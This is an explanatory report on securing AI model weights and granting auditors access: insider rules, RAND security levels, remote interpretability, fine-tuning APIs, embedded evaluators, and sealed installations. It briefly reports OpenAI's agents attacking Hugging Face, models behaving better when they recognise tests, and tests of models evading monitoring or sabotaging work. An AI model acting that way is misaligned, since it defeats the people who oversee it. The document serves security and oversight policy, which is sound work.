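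Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to the weights. It said in May 2025 that the person asking must give a reason and that the permission expires automatically. Suppose 50 engineers each need the weights for four hours a month. If their access were permanent, a thief who took over any of their accounts could start copying at once. With temporary access, each account would have permission only about half a percent of the time, and the thief would otherwise have to wait or persuade the second employee to approve a false request.

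That person has to pay attention, though. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that employees reviewing its coding agent's commands would probably miss even simple disguises, most likely because nearly all the commands are harmless and the reviewers stop being careful. People who approve one legitimate request for the weights after another could become careless too. Two employees could also collude.

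Anthropic classifies insiders as basic or sophisticated by their access, not their skill. An insider is sophisticated if they can get into the systems that process the weights, even if they have to request access first, and basic otherwise. An expert hacker in the sales department would therefore be a basic insider, while a new engineer who can request access for an afternoon would be a sophisticated one.

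Anthropic's security target covers only basic insiders, so the two-person rule mostly applies to people the company doesn't promise to stop. Following RAND's advice to authorise fewer people also helps, because it shrinks that group.

### What tighter access costs

Each approval takes time, and a researcher with a new idea can't simply copy a model to whichever machines are free. Security also requires staff, and in May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles.

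By December 2026 Anthropic had set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. Dario Amodei called this a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also wanted the time for alignment work, so only part of the delay can be attributed to protecting the weights.

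Protecting a developer's ideas costs even more. RAND's second security level already requires a developer to keep weights on servers and off laptops, which rules out many kinds of attack. No company can confine research insights this way, because its researchers carry them in their heads. RAND recommended in 2026 that developers divide research into compartments so that few people know all of it. At the highest level, its measures include a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that such measures would be expensive, but disagreed about whether they would be worth it.

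RAND considers it reasonable for a developer to protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2, if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. However, someone who steals the weights may be able to work out some of the insights behind them.

### Why auditors want more than answers

Outside auditors have usually tested models the way customers use them, by sending requests and reading the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues against relying on this. An auditor who can only send requests finds a fault only by hitting on a prompt that triggers it. If the model refuses, the auditor may not know whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Asking the model to explain its answer doesn't help much, because such explanations are often unreliable.

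Internal access would make the courier firm's rule against fireworks easier to find. An auditor who phones for estimates would discover the rule only by asking about a parcel of fireworks. If the firm also disclosed its intermediate results for an ordinary trip (14 minutes for distance, 6 for stops and 0 for fireworks), the auditor would notice the fireworks term on the first call.

A language model's intermediate results, called activations, are hard to read, but auditors can look for the pattern behind a certain behaviour and suppress it, as abliteration does with refusals. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, auditors who found the pattern behind that recognition could suppress it and run the test again. With access to the weights or a suitable tool, they can also calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a harmful answer, instead of guessing.

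Fine-tuning can show what a thief could do with the model. An audit with the refusals intact gives only a lower bound on that, as CAISI warned about its own test of GLM-5.2. Anthropic trains a version of each of its commercial models to refuse less, and uses it to estimate the worst that could happen if someone stole the model or found a very effective jailbreak. Anthropic reports that this version of Claude Opus 4.6 almost never refused outright, even when instructed to. The rare exceptions involved suicide methods and the handling of model weights. A developer could let auditors use such a version through a restricted API, without giving them the weights or asking them to remove the refusals themselves.

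Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, code and information about training. Some questions can't be answered from the finished model, even with all its weights. For example, an auditor needs training records to find out whether a developer ignored warnings during training.

### Experiments on a model someone else holds

An auditor can study activations without holding the weights if the developer runs the experiments. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an academic project in the United States, offers this kind of access to open-weight models. A researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to read or change, and the project's servers run it on a model that may be too large for the researcher's university to run.

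Doing this with a secret model is riskier, because activations reveal far more than text does. In the courier's case, someone who sees the 14 and the 6 separately can work out both weights from one call instead of two. Similarly, someone who sees enough of the numbers going into and out of one of a language model's multiplications can solve for the weights used in it. A dishonest researcher could also get the weights without any algebra, by writing a program that copies them straight into its results.

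The size of the weights helps the developer here, as it does with other limits on outgoing data. If each researcher can download 1 GB of results a day, one researcher would need about five and a half years to download a 2 TB weight file.

That limit would also constrain honest researchers. In a model with 80 layers, each of which passes on 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes for every token, the activations come to about 1.3 megabytes per token. Saving them all for some 2,300 answers of 500 words would fill 2 TB, while the text of those answers would take up only 7 megabytes. Researchers would have to do most of their analysis on the developer's machines and take out only averages, charts and selected examples.

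Fine-tuning APIs work on the same principle. The auditor supplies training examples, and the developer trains a separate copy of the model on them and lets the auditor query it. The retrained weights never leave the developer's servers, and the developer can delete them after the audit.

Someone could use a fine-tuning service to train away a model's safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its protections might not pass its own tests if untrusted users could fine-tune a model without moderation. In February 2026, its most capable model with a fine-tuned customer version was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that didn't require its stronger protections. Auditors who want to know how easily someone could retrain Anthropic's best model would need a separate arrangement, with checks on who they are and what they train.

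An auditor who uses a remote tool, rather than a copy of the weights, has to trust that the developer is running the model it claims and hasn't substituted a better-behaved one. The developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file in advance. The attestation used in confidential computing could then prove that the machine running the audit had loaded the same file.

### Auditors in the building

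Developers can also give outside auditors access to internal material. This access grew quickly during 2026, starting with documents and unreleased models. For its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, the nonprofit METR read five passages that the public can't see and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes another exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

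The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July led to calls for more access. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, who had proposed limits on outgoing data in 2024, went to OpenAI to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. The investigators needed more time and more people, which a copy of the weights would not have given them.

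In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work on these terms. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people do harm. It wants evaluators to see this information and publish their conclusions. Evaluators must not own shares in the company they assess.

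Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to omit certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four groups of assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the company as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Goodfire's researchers will analyse the models' internal workings. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether any model has tried to, and whether OpenAI would notice.

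Many safety researchers thought this fell well short of OpenAI's promise. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though assessors can ask to speak to others, and it can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said no assessor could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

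Some of these restrictions protect secrets and others protect OpenAI from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The publication rules could have been worse, since OpenAI may not demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions. The limits on conversations are harder to justify on security grounds, because talking to an unapproved employee doesn't make it easier for an auditor to steal a 2 TB file.

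Giving evaluators full employee-like access carries a risk to the weights. METR has said evaluators should ideally be able to use a developer's code and infrastructure much as an employee doing similar research would. If that access let them request time on systems that process the weights, they would be sophisticated insiders by Anthropic's definition. But six evaluators using company equipment, subject to the same approvals as everyone else, would add little to the number of insiders a developer already has. Sending a copy of the weights to each evaluator's office would be far riskier.

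Before OpenAI's announcement, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that assessments might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers ignored their findings. Developers could still ignore the findings even if they gave auditors all the access they wanted.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic made a further case for auditors in December 2026. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit.

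The main problem with using pretraining loss as a measure is that later training can make a model much more capable without changing it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general ability. Kaplan proposed combining several measures instead, including outside auditors who work inside the companies and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. A customer with an API can't measure the pretraining loss of a finished chatbot or see how much AI is speeding up a developer's research. If companies agree to limits on things like these, somebody with access to their internal systems has to check that they comply. Amodei wants legislation to require this access.

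### Networks that can't reach an API

A government agency may be unable to use an ordinary API because its questions are secret. An analyst who asks a model to interpret a satellite photograph reveals that the photograph exists, and often why someone took it. The model therefore has to run inside the agency's isolated network, as o3 does at Los Alamos. A private company may have a similar problem. An electricity supplier, for instance, may isolate the network that controls its power stations.

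The agency still doesn't have to hold the weights. Anthropic offers a family of models called Claude Gov on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, which are isolated data centres for the US government. Amazon hosts the models, and officials send them requests much as other customers do, but within the isolated system. All of these officials must have at least a Secret clearance and work from approved networks.

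In return, Anthropic gave up some control. It said in February 2026 that it did not monitor how these customers used the models, although it monitors its public service. An agency can monitor its own staff, but then it is judging its own conduct.

Claude Gov also refuses less than the public models, because national security work often involves subjects that those models avoid. When Anthropic tested the version based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model cooperated much more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, sometimes more than the company had intended. Anthropic found little or no change in the model's tendency to deceive or to sabotage work, though infrastructure limitations meant it had to use a simpler version of its usual tests. These tests matter more than for a public model, because Anthropic can't watch how the model is used afterwards.

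Sonnet 4.5 was not Anthropic's best model in February 2026, so an isolated customer may also have to accept an older model. That limits what a thief could gain from the classified copy.

### Sealed installations

Some customers can't use a special cloud, or want the machines in their own building. The developer could give them an ordinary file of weights, as OpenAI apparently did at Los Alamos. Any administrator with enough access could then copy the file, retrain the model or remove its refusals.

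A sealed installation is meant to let a customer run the model without being able to do those things. The developer delivers encrypted weights together with approved software, and the machine decrypts the weights only inside hardware protected by confidential computing. People in the building use the model through an API on their own network. Since 2025 Google has sold its Gemini models for use on isolated machines in customers' buildings, with confidential computing as part of the design.

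Sealing the weights is useless if the customer's administrators can read the key, so the key has to stay inside the protected hardware. The developer can also make the key expire, say every three months, and deliver a new one by hand. A 32-byte key is much easier to deliver than a new model. If the developer stops renewing the key, the installation stops working when the current one expires, so the developer can still cut off access, though not immediately.

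A customer might dislike that arrangement for the same reason. A military that depends on a model won't want a company to be able to switch it off by missing a delivery, particularly during a war. It may also refuse to run software on a classified network that its own staff can't inspect. The developer can let the customer examine the software without revealing the weights, but no technical measure can settle a dispute over expiry, so one of them has to trust the other.

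Sealing works best against a careless administrator or an ordinary thief. The customer keeps the hardware in its own building for years, and the attacks of October 2025 showed that researchers with modest equipment can defeat some of these protections. An intelligence agency would have far better equipment. A developer that doesn't trust a government with its weights shouldn't put a sealed copy in that government's building.

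A customer that needs an isolated model, but not the best one, can use an open-weight model. The electricity supplier could run Kimi K3 on its own servers, and nobody would have to keep the weights secret.

### The types of access compared

In the table below, revoking access only stops future use.

| Type of access | What it allows | What it exposes | Can the developer revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
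| Text-only API | Asking questions and building products | Answers that others can use for distillation | Yes, from the next request |
| API for a version that refuses less | Measuring dangerous abilities | Harmful answers | Yes, from the next request |
| Fine-tuning API | Adapting a model, or testing how easily its safeguards come off | A retrained model that may have lost its refusals | Yes, and the developer can delete the retrained model |
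| Remote experiments | Reading and changing activations | Internal data that could reveal weights if enough of it leaves | Yes, from the next experiment |
| Supervised work on the premises | Checking code, training records and internal models | Trade secrets, which visitors can remember | Yes, but not what visitors have learned |
| Temporary staff access to the weights | Installing, converting and repairing the file | The whole file, for a limited time | Yes, it expires by itself, but a stolen copy doesn't |
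| Hosting on an isolated cloud | Using the model with secret data | Weights on the host's machines, and use the developer may not see | Only with the host's cooperation |
| Sealed installation | Using the model in the customer's own building | Encrypted weights, to anyone who can defeat the hardware | Slowly, if the key expires |
| Full possession | Running, copying, studying and retraining the model | Everything in the file | No |
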